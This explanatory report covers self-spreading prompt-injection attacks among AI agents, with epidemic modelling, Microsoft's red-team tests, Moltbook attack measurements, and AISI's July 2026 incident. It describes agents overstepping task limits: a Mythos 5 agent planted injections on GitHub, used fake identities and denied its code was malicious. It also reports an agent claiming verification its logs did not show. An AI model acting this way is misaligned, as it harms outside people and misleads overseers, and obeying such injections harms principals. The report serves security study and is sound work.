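*AgentWorm* labels β as R0 in its projection, but in epidemiology R0 is the number of new infections that one case causes before it recovers, when everyone else is susceptible. In the SIS model this is β/γ, and an outbreak grows if it exceeds 1. In the example, β is 0.5, so a reader who took it for R0 would conclude that the attack dies out. But with 5% of agents cleaned per cycle, an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average and infects ten others if they are all clean, so the true R0 is 10. *AgentWorm* also gives the correct ratio, which is between 21 and 32 for the five models under its continuous rates. The label does not affect the projected curves.

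Papadopoulos and colleagues also state the threshold as a number of contacts. An idea tends to spread if each agent that holds it meets more than 1/p others. In the example, that threshold is ten, and an infected agent has 100 contacts before it recovers.

An attack grows only if p is greater than γ/k, which is 1% in the example, so agents must be more resistant when each infected agent reaches more of them. An attack that succeeds 0.1% of the time would not grow with five contacts per cycle, but it would grow on a forum where every infected agent's posts reached 100 new readers per cycle, because the threshold there is 0.05%.

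### Where the model's assumptions fail

The SIS projection makes three assumptions that don't hold on a real platform: agents meet at random, all are equally easy to infect, and nobody fixes the weakness during the outbreak.

#### Random contact

On most networks, a few accounts have far more contacts than the rest. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of mathematical models, reports that the threshold for spread disappears when contacts are extremely unevenly distributed, so even a weak infection can persist. Strictly, the result applies only to idealised networks of unlimited size, but it suggests that popular accounts could sustain an attack that would die out among average ones.

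*Share-Borne AI Virus* found that an attack spread unevenly among agents that never messaged one another. Each agent had its own user and memory, and the users exchanged ordinary files, such as reports. When an agent read a poisoned file, it could save the attack in its memory and add it to files it wrote later. Agents often garbled the attack when they passed it on, so in the main tests they also sent each new file to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy.

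In the larger simulations, with 30 agents and three poisoned files, agents infected early on passed the attack to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. But 53% of infected agents infected no others, while the 20% that spread the attack most caused 69% of the transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. Infections grew steadily, by about one every two time steps, because clean agents seldom opened an infected file. In a network like this one, an outbreak would probably take much longer than the seven or eight cycles in the *AgentWorm* projection.

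#### Equal susceptibility

Within each of those simulations, every agent ran on the same model, and how far the attack spread depended heavily on which model that was. In the smaller simulations, with three to 12 agents, the attack reached 38% of agents on GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to their evolved attacks. Even when they placed an attack in the model's own instructions, it deleted the text and warned the next agent. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

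Immune agents protect the others because contacts with them don't spread the infection. If a share s of the population is immune, the infected share levels off at 1 − s − γ/β. In the example with 90% infected, making half the agents immune would lower the infected share to 40% of the whole population, or 80% of the agents that can catch the infection. At least 90% would have to be immune to prevent the outbreak.

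#### No patching

In the SIS model, a cleaned agent is as vulnerable as before. A real developer could lower p for all its users at once by updating a model or filter, but the update has to come early. If each agent in the example became immune only after its owner cleaned it, the outbreak would end, but nearly every agent would have been infected first.

Cleaning can also be less effective than in the model. An old file can reinfect a cleaned agent even if no infected agent contacts it. In one run in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections.

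### Microsoft's test on a live platform

Simulations leave out the history and relationships that agents build up over time. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been active for weeks. Each acted for a human principal and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a version of GPT-5. A timer activated the agents every few minutes. They posted in a public forum, sent private messages, traded goods and made payments.

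The platform already had some protections. Agents voted on one another's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to certain tools. An agent had to wait 30 minutes between posts and could use its tools only a limited number of times.

#### The relay message

The researchers sent one agent a private message that described a relay game. They asked the agent to look up private data in its principal's wallet, send the data back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions to it.

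All six agents in the test group passed the message on, and each chose the next target itself. After six hops the message returned to the first agent. It kept circulating for more than 12 minutes and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for.

The message asked each agent to recruit only one other, so it moved along a chain and did not multiply. A version that asked for two recruits could have spread much faster if the agents had obeyed. The test group had only six members, so the result does not show how far the message would have travelled among the other agents.

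#### The smear

In another test, the attacker tried to ruin an agent's reputation without posting anything itself. It manipulated a second, trusted agent into writing on the forum that the target was behaving suspiciously. It then prompted a few more agents to upvote the post and add invented evidence in the comments.

The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents made up details, such as that the target had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. Nothing in the public record connected the post to the attacker, and the posting agent's principal had not approved it.

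Fewer agents joined in than the number of comments suggests. The agent that wrote the post also wrote 108 of the comments, more than a third, and the attacker had prompted some of the other participants. Even so, the attacker had to manipulate only a few agents directly. Votes and comments made the post more visible, which drew in more agents and produced more false evidence.

#### Three fake auditors

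A cautious agent may ask others to confirm a claim before acting on it. Microsoft Research tested whether an attacker could exploit this habit with a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, and each wrote to the victim in different words about the same invented audit. Each also named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it, so any attempt to check the story led back to the attacker.

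Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, a summary of each conversation, and the times and number of messages. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed its earlier interactions. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, so the attacker could influence its later behaviour. One agent reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system's logs contained no sign of this.

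Other agents refused, and one of them wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". Confirmation is evidence only if the sources are independent, and an agent that sees only messages has little way of knowing whether they are. Registering the three accounts required only the platform's standard sign-up.

#### An untraceable request

The researchers also used a go-between agent to question a target agent that held sensitive information about its principal. The attacker told the go-between that it was the target's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the target's setup and report back. The go-between introduced itself warmly to the target and turned the short instruction into its own questionnaire instead of forwarding the message.

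Over five messages, the target disclosed a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact, all of which the go-between passed to the attacker. The target never received any text written by the attacker, so an investigator would need the go-between's messages as well as the target's to find out who was behind the questions. In other cases, agents forwarded false security alerts to their principals, so the attacker's message reached people the attacker had never contacted.

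Rewording weakened *AgentWorm* as it passed from agent to agent, but it made this attack more convincing. The agent relaying the request only had to preserve its purpose, and that agent's phrasing sounded more natural than the attacker's.

#### Agents that became cautious

A few agents developed defensive habits without being explicitly asked to. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, though it had been given only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data. Another responded to discussion of the attacks with a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Agents later refused attacks that had previously worked, and echoed the manifesto's language when they refused.

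Caution can therefore spread through the same channels as an attack. The effect may have been small, however. Microsoft Research had no comparison group without the manifesto and does not report how much refusals increased. It presents all these tests as case studies and gives no success rates, so they show that such attacks can work on a live platform but not how often they do. At least two of the models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

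### What favours and limits spread

An attack that works on one agent will often work on others that run on the same model, which helps it spread. Producing text also takes few resources, and once a worm is spreading, its victims supply the resources to copy it, as they did in the relay game.

A worm spreads better if it gets into a file that the software loads automatically. In chains studied by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had saved the attack in SOUL.md, which is part of their standing instructions, infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. Agents that had saved it elsewhere did so in 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it again. Zha and Wang found that agents were especially likely to obey text from task lists that the software presents the same way as a user's message. One such list is the heartbeat checklist, which an agent rereads without any further action by the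 attacker.

Whether an attack spreads also depends on where agents encounter it. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook and tried to evolve attacks that could spread through its posts. The method that had worked for private messages failed. Agents were more suspicious of text from social media, and unrelated posts diluted the attack. The only version with moderate success persuaded agents running on Gemini 3 Flash to run a script, which then overwrote their instructions as an ordinary computer virus would. The researchers also examined the real Moltbook and found several attempts at such attacks, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

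Having other work also protected agents, mainly because infected ones turned to that work and didn't pass the attack on. A short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves made agents almost totally immune, and some persuaded the infected agent to remove the attack. Warnings worked less well against *AgentWorm*. The most specific ones tested reduced its success rate from 65% to 37%.

Limits on how often agents can act slow an outbreak by reducing the number of contacts an infected agent can make in an hour. If owners keep cleaning agents at the same hourly rate, a strict enough limit can bring the infection rate β below the recovery rate γ. But a limit on posting does little to stop thousands of agents from reading a post that is already up, so it works better against worms than against broadcasts.

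Better models lower the success rate, which reduces β in proportion. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as an earlier model on its hardest benchmark of direct injections. If an improvement of that size also applied to worms, β in the earlier example would fall from 0.5 to about 0.08. The outbreak would then level off at 40% of agents instead of 90% if 5% of infected agents were cleaned per cycle, and it would die out if 10% were cleaned.

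Attackers can respond to a resistant model by searching for longer. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used an AI agent to develop its attacks, and needed 4,002 development runs to find one that spread reliably on GPT-5.6 Luna. It stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about one attack in five was getting past the first infected agent. Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage.

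## What happened when AI agents shared a social network?

Within days of Moltbook's launch, accounts were trying to make other agents hand over passwords, send cryptocurrency and vote for posts. Researchers have since analysed millions of posts, and their estimates of the hostile share range from 0.35% to more than a quarter. Nearly all of this research measures attempts, because a post rarely shows what an agent did after reading it. The main exception is an experiment in which a security company planted links on the forum and received visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses. People or simple scripts ran many of the accounts, so Moltbook is better evidence about attacks on agents than about what agents do by themselves.

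### The first attacks

*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from Moltbook's first three days. It found instructions planted for agents to read in 506 of the posts (2.6%). A typical instruction was to upvote the post and follow a certain account. It came with the commands for doing so through Moltbook's API, the interface through which programs use the site.

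Riegler and Gautam found that one account made 61% of the attempts to inject API commands and produced 86% of the manipulative content. The account, named after Adolf Hitler, urged other agents to follow it and told them that their hesitation was "trained compliance". But these shares are based on very few cases: 17 of 28 comments containing API commands, and 18 of 21 matches for manipulative wording. They also leave out the 506 posts, where another account, thehackerman, was the most prolific author, with 60.

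*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) examined a larger sample, 228,684 posts from the first 17 days, which contained many more posts by thehackerman. It found that this account and another, Hackerclaw, had flooded the forum twice on 31 January. One flood of 5,295 posts offered to trade votes under an anti-human slogan, and 4,999 of them appeared in a single minute. The other consisted of 1,884 friendly greetings with hidden text that imitated system instructions and told agents to upvote and follow. It peaked at 1,018 posts in a minute.

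10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts and posted through a program. Moltbook did not yet require agents to solve a puzzle before posting, though a person or a language model can get around that puzzle anyway. The two floods together equal about a sixth of the posts that 10a Labs classified as harmful.

Other samples also show a few accounts producing much of the harmful material, though none dominates as in the first three days. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten of 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative or malicious posts and comments. Those ten received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, traced 27% of the injections in a first sample to one account, but only 3.1% of those in a larger sample. The second figure looks too low, because the account's 1,137 injections in the first sample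 would make up 8% of the larger sample's total if the larger sample includes the first.

### What the attackers wanted

10a Labs sorted the most serious posts into 74 classes. Some posts offered skills that would have given their authors lasting access to an agent. Others contained commands for the agent to run on its owner's computer, or requests for its API keys, which programs use as passwords. One account offered free access to a Claude model through an outside server, whose operator could have read and altered everything that passed through it.

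*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covered the network's first nine days, with 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Software searched the text for patterns typical of seven kinds of attack and found 15,915 instances. Of these, 31.9% were social engineering, mostly appeals to agents to free themselves from human control, and 3.7% were prompt injection. The paper concludes that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection.

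These percentages measure how often attackers tried each method, not how often it worked. The comparison also leaves out the largest category, "API injection", at 61.5%. If "API injection" means planting API commands for other agents to carry out, as in Riegler and Gautam's report, it is a form of prompt injection, and the two categories together would make up about 65% of the attacks, twice the share of social engineering.

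*Agents in the Wild* also reports that hostile posts received six times the engagement of normal ones, based on average scores of 309.3 and 51.3. They received only 2.1 times as many comments. The scores are doubtful. Four posts had between 585,000 and 731,000 points each, and another post described a flaw in the voting system and included code that exploited it by sending 50 votes at once. The paper's averages imply about 5,600 hostile posts, so two with 730,000 points each would explain the entire gap in average score.

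Later data contain no such scores. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) recorded a highest score of 8,014 among 2.6 million posts, so Moltbook had probably corrected the earlier totals or removed the posts that had them. The sixfold figure is therefore weak evidence that agents preferred hostile content.

#### Bait for agents with wallets

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an attack that seems to have been meant for agents able to spend cryptocurrency. An account complained that its owner abused it and said that in revenge it would share the private key to his wallet, which would let anyone spend his money. The post was bait to draw agents to the account's other threads, which contained the injection. The injection told agents to create a skill for transferring funds that would never ask for confirmation.

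Another account began a post by claiming that the post was already popular, and upvotes from agents then made it popular. This resembles the laboratory finding that models follow what their peers appear to do, although nobody tested whether the agents would have upvoted the post without the claim.

Some agents recognised these tricks. They explained in the comments why the popularity claim worked, and warned others not to process the wallet thread. Zenity Labs did not confirm that any agent had transferred money.

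### How other agents replied

Warnings like these may have been fairly common. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* used a word list to flag posts that urged some action, 18.4% of the total, and sorted 5,712 comments by keyword. Cautionary comments made up a larger share of replies to flagged posts than of replies to other posts. The paper interprets this as agents regulating one another without human moderators.

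The method does not rule out other explanations. The word list also flagged harmless tips, and any comment containing a word such as "unsafe" or "risky" counted as a warning, though such words could also appear in a friendly discussion of security. Most comments fitted none of the categories.

*Agents in the Wild* looked only at replies to attacks. It classified 7.5% as defensive and 4.9% as compliant, while 17% discussed the post as a philosophical question. An agent that wrote a compliant reply may not have done what the attack asked. In Microsoft's live test, for example, an agent reported completing a task, but there was no sign of it in the agent's logs.

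Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. Their data cover 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, and only 1,084 of the comments received a downvote. Votes therefore did little to hide harmful comments, though agents may still have written warnings.

Agents also had few conversations in which one could talk another out of something. In the same data, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and in 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply. When one agent replied to another, the second wrote back about 3% of the time, while rates of 30% to 60% are common in human communities. The crawler missed some nested replies, so the true figures are probably somewhat less extreme. A warning could still help an agent that read the comments before acting, but the post's author would rarely have answered it.

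*Agents in the Wild* found that 51.2% of comments on Moltbook were exact copies of a template rather than written for the post. One of these comments appeared 10,637 times. But *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that, as on human forums, a few agents produced much of the activity and interest in a post faded over time. These patterns can arise even if agents barely respond to what others write.

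### An experiment on the live forum

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes a test of whether posts on Moltbook could make agents act outside the platform. The researchers published posts linking to a harmless page and recorded the internet address of every visitor.

The researchers wrote their first post by hand, and it drew five upvotes and a few visits. When they reused it, Moltbook suspended the account for posting duplicate content, and a modified version got no response. They then saved a copy of Moltbook's list of new posts, inserted their own drafts and showed the list to test agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The agents mostly ignored simple injections, and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. They responded better to stories about investigating a network of agents, to open questions, and to mentions of skills or heartbeats.

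The researchers then generated many different posts along these lines and published them from several accounts, which also upvoted one another's posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers' accounts. Within a week, the page received about 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 addresses in over 70 countries. Other agents republished variations of the posts.

Opening a link is better evidence of influence than a count of hostile posts, because it is an action that the researchers could observe. But the number of addresses may not match the number of agents, since several agents can share one address and one agent can use several. The researchers also did not know how many agents had seen the posts, so they could not calculate a success rate. Many owners would allow their agents to open a link, and an agent that opened one might still have refused to send money or reveal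 a password.

Zenity Labs observed hundreds of active agents, while Moltbook's public image suggested tens of thousands. Zenity treated its count as a lower bound. Spam pushed a post off the list of new posts within about ten minutes, so most agents would never have seen it. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted more than 15,000 active agents a day in early February.

The same crowding limits what an attacker can achieve with one post. To stay visible, the researchers needed several accounts and a steady supply of new text, both of which were easy to get. They could not rely on the list of popular posts instead, because some posts had stayed at the top for more than 17 days. Agents returned to those posts at every heartbeat, so some had collected over 100,000 comments. Upvotes grew more slowly than comments because an agent's second upvote on a post cancelled its first.

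### Why the counts differ

Estimates of how much content on Moltbook was hostile vary widely, mainly because researchers counted different things.

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts, 3 days | Planted instructions | 2.6% |
| *Agents in the Wild* | 483,065 posts and comments, 9 days | Seven kinds of attack | 3% to 4% |
| *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* | 39,026 posts | Words that urge an action | 18.4% |
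| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 17 days | Toxic, manipulative or malicious content | 18.28% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.5 million posts and comments, up to 40 days | Toxic, manipulative or malicious content | 27.6% |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | Injections, including hidden advertising | 10.07% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 2.6 million posts, 78 days | Eleven patterns typical of injections | 0.35% |

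The two figures of about 18% are unrelated. One includes harmless advice that contains a word such as "use", and the other includes insults that contain no instructions. The narrower counts better indicate how often an agent would meet a planted command.

Results also differed between two studies that described their three harmful categories in nearly identical words. 10a Labs classified 1.48% of posts as malicious, while Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 7.2% of posts and comments as malicious. 10a Labs used a language model to find malicious posts and had a security expert check them. Zerhoudi and colleagues included later weeks and labelled each text automatically by comparing it with examples that people had already labelled. The expert's check makes 10a Labs' malicious labels more trustworthy, but the expert did not look for malicious posts that the model had missed.

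The date of a measurement matters because the forum's content changed quickly. Two studies led by the same research group found planted instructions in 2.6% of posts from the first three days and 0.35% of posts over 78 days. The longer period had many more injections, 9,247 compared with 506, but the total number of posts grew faster. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* reports that experiments and manipulation dominated at first, and that spam and cryptocurrency posts increased later. Cryptocurrency posts rose from 19.3% of the early sample to 64.1% of the long one.

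The researchers did not capture every post. The software behind the 78-day archive normally fetched 50 posts every two minutes, so it would miss most of the posts if 1,000 appeared in one minute. Gautam and colleagues estimate that it captured fewer than 10% of the posts from 9 February, the busiest day. Such gaps may explain why the early sample has only 60 posts by thehackerman.

Keane reports that the injection rate fell from 18.85% in the first sample to 10.07% in the larger one. But the first sample had 4,209 injections among 47,735 items, which is 8.8%, so the rate rose slightly. Using the same method on two smaller platforms for agents, Keane found rates of 0.5% on Clawk and 2.51% on 4claw. Keane attributes the difference to platform design, though the three sites may also have attracted different users.

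### Who controlled the accounts?

Early admirers saw Moltbook as a society of independent machines. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* quotes the AI developer Andrej Karpathy, who called the network "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2026) that the activity on Moltbook was "mostly performative" and partly faked, but deserved attention as a warning about agent security.

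People could control what appeared on the forum. An owner could give an agent the exact wording of a post, or write a configuration file that made it behave aggressively. Riegler told Simula that people had instructed the worst accounts to act as they did. A person could also post without an agent. For Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, a researcher joined the site posing as an agent. 10a Labs cites an estimate that people may have influenced a majority of active accounts.

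Wiz's figure of 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registrations suggests that some owners ran many accounts. *Agents in the Wild* searched accounts that posted or commented for signs of shared control, such as numbered names, identical posts and matching hours of activity, and found at least one sign in 13.7% of them. In the largest case, 136 accounts posted the same command for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. The 13.7% is only a rough guide because it includes accounts that replied to their own posts, which an independent agent might also do, and leaves out operators who varied their names and wording.

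Other accounts were probably run by scripts rather than by people or language models. Zerhoudi and colleagues found one that had posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. A language model could hardly read a post and write a reply in that time, so the account was probably sending prepared text.

The timing of activity gives conflicting evidence about whether people were directing the agents. *Agents in the Wild* found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and inferred that people were directing most agents in real time. But an agent running on a laptop stops when its owner turns the laptop off, even if the owner never tells it what to post. Gautam and colleagues found that activity over 78 days was spread almost evenly around the clock, as one would expect from automated accounts.

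#### The exposed database

In Moltbook's first days, a post might not have come from the agent named on it. The site had left its database open, and anyone who found it could take control of any agent. According to *What Is Moltbook?*, a single request was enough to take over an account, and outsiders could add injections to existing posts without logging in. The database held 1.5 million API keys, along with messages in which agents had shared keys for other services, such as OpenAI's. Moltbook temporarily shut down and replaced all its agents' keys.

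An outsider could have written or altered agents' posts during that time, which weakens any conclusion about individual agents from that period. An attacker could also have endangered readers by adding a command to a post that agents already trusted.

Agents may also have leaked API keys in public. *Agents in the Wild* found 572 strings that looked like API keys, posted by 101 agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested many of the keys and other credentials in their own data and could not confirm that any worked, though the owners may have cancelled some before the test.

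#### Does it matter who wrote a post?

10a Labs argues that an attack is equally dangerous to the agent that reads it whether a person or another agent wrote it. This is right for an owner who wants to protect an agent. It also means the evidence from Moltbook about attacks and weak security does not depend on how independent the agents were.

Claims about the agents' own tendencies depend on who decided what a post said, since an agent's owner may have dictated it. Posts hostile to humanity were rare in any case. *Agents in the Wild* counted 646 anti-human posts (0.47%) and 13,644 pro-human posts (9.92%).

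### What became of Moltbook

Moltbook tightened its rules during February, with mixed results. From 8 February it limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average number of first-day actions per agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0. On 14 February it banned cryptocurrency promotion from its main section. Posts about cryptocurrency in that section fell from about 24,000 to 4,200 a day, but other posts declined too, so the share about cryptocurrency fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

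On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a mathematical puzzle before a new post became visible. In the following week, the number of posts more than doubled, and the share marked as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook also relaxed its rules on following other agents that day, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the heartbeat instructions and told agents not to post just because time had passed. The number of posts then fell by about half.

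Meta announced on 10 March that it was acquiring Moltbook (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). According to Cyprus Mail (2026), the deal took Moltbook's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, to Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Meta did not disclose the price. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Moltbook a likely fad but thought the technology behind it offered a glimpse of the future.

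Gautam and colleagues recorded a median of 20,421 posts a day in March and April, with no visible change around the date the sale was announced. In October, De Marzo and colleagues updated an analysis of the forum to cover more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. So only a small minority of the 2.9 million agents registered by June seem to have ever taken part.

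## Have AI agents tried to manipulate other AI systems without being told to?

At least one AI agent has tried to manipulate other AI systems without being told to. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 planted instructions for coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It also left a false message there for the next AI system to read. AISI wrote the agent's instructions and kept its logs, so this evidence is much stronger than any from Moltbook. In another well-known case, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked an AI code reviewer in February, but someone had probably built it for such attacks.

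### The test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in the network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cybersecurity work. The public cannot use the models without these filters.

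In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. AISI traces the actions mainly to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

That agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a real project that it mistook for part of the test. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When another user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and had a second fake account vouch for the change. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm.

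### Text written for other AI systems

The agent wrote some of its text for software to read. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows two examples. One was a bug report with hidden instructions for coding agents. The other was a message that imitated an automated bot and said the malicious change was approved and only needed merging.

The bug report was a prompt injection, while the bot message contained false evidence instead of a command. Both count as manipulation because they relied on disguise and the project's maintainers would have objected to them. AISI describes the attacks as unsuccessful, although a suspicious member of the public opened the malicious code in an isolated environment and briefly gave the agent access to that environment. The incident shows that an agent will attempt this kind of manipulation, but not that it works on other agents.

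One agent instead left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. According to Noqta, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a GitHub access token that another agent had left exposed. That agent was probably running on Mythos 5, a different developer's model and the only other one that took unsanctioned actions.

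These messages are harder to call manipulation, because they openly offered real help and did not deceive the later agents about what they were getting. But the offer drew those agents further outside the test AISI had designed, much as a colleague's example led agents to cheat in the experiments on peer behaviour. In the Hugging Face incident the same month, thousands of OpenAI's agents also joined in what their peers were doing, exchanging more than 70,000 messages on a shared board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

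### Why the agents broke out of the task

AISI's main explanation is that the agents were trying to complete a hard task and kept looking for new routes when the obvious ones failed. Nobody told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, AISI had also given them the wrong task description, which made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope. Some agents with the right description behaved the same way, so the wrong description cannot be the whole explanation.

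The instructions did not forbid agents to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people. AISI had not thought such rules necessary for models with safety training. A reader's comment on Schneier's post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* quotes the published prompt's instruction not to give up if the first approach failed. This is ordinary advice for a difficult task, but it could have encouraged an agent to try routes that AISI had not considered.

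The security writer Bruce Schneier concludes from the prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. He compares them to a genie that grants a wish in a way its owner did not intend. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute makes a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that led to the incident.

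The developers at first emphasised the test conditions. OpenAI told Scientific American that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use, and Anthropic called for stronger shared standards for building and securing tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic later accepted that the model's behaviour had also contributed, and paused some external cybersecurity tests. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that by October Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

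Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, is less willing to attribute the incident to its setting. He told Scientific American that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes when these looked useful. The developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this, so he takes their failure as a sign that the problem is hard.

### Did the agent know its targets were real?

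The loophole explanation is more convincing if the agent thought everyone it deceived was part of the exercise. A hacking test can include simulated people, and deceiving them might be a legitimate way to solve it. In August, AISI said the evidence was mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent concluded that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", although the agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the scenario.

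To investigate further, AISI researchers recreated the incident in a simulation without internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*). They started from the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 had in its context just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. Then they let the model continue, and separately asked it about the attack.

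With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 trials.

An explicit prohibition had far more effect than evidence that the target was real. This supports AISI's view that the missing rule mattered, and it fits part of Schneier's explanation. However, loopholes cannot explain the three trials in which the model ignored the prohibition, even if a summary carries less authority than a user's instruction. Simple confusion also cannot explain why the model attacked in situations where it recognised the harm when asked. The recreation was a simulation, so the model may have responded partly to signs of that.

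Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended partly on whether they would let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested.

Mythos 5's most common argument, made in about 90% of its answers, was about a file called CLAUDE.md, which gives project instructions to Claude coding assistants. Mythos 5 treated the file as bait placed by the test's designers, and often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. But many human programmers use coding assistants and keep such files. A real person's use of AI could therefore make an attacking agent more likely to treat both the person and the assistant as legitimate targets.

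### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Five months earlier, an attacker had used the same kind of file to try to take control of an AI code reviewer. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes a GitHub account of that name that attacked at least seven software projects between 21 February and 2 March. Most of its attacks exploited ordinary weaknesses in the automated processes that check proposed code. Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks.

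One of the projects used Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to review changes automatically. On 28 February, hackerbot-claw proposed a change that replaced the contents of the project's CLAUDE.md file with instructions for the reviewer to alter another file, save the change to the project and post a comment approving the attacker's work. The project's software loaded the new file as trusted guidance. After this attempt failed, the attacker tried again with instructions that looked like normal review guidelines.

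Claude refused both times and warned the maintainers not to accept the changes. Pillar Security, which also works in AI security, reports that Claude detected and refused the injection within 82 seconds. If the attack had deceived Claude, it could not have altered any files because the project had restricted its tools, but it could still have posted the false approval as a comment.

The campaign also targeted other AI systems. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026) summarises the software company Datadog's account of how its systems caught an attempt to manipulate a model that sorted bug reports. Pillar Security links the campaign to a code editor extension published with stolen credentials. The extension started programmers' AI assistants with very broad permissions and prompted them to collect secrets.

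#### How autonomous was it?

The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Sharma accepts this description, but Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, calls the account only "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Its speed and persistence are consistent with an agent. For example, it made six attempts on one project over 18 hours and changed its approach along the way. But a person could have directed those attempts or used a model to write them.

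Even if the agent was fully autonomous, this would not be a case of unprompted manipulation. The account said its method included a catalogue of 47 kinds of weakness to scan for and exploit. An owner who equips an agent this way has made attacking its goal, although the agent may have chosen by itself to target the AI reviewer. Only the agent's instructions and logs could show whether it did. The campaign is better evidence about the defender, a commercial model that resisted two real attacks on a public platform.

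### How often does this happen?

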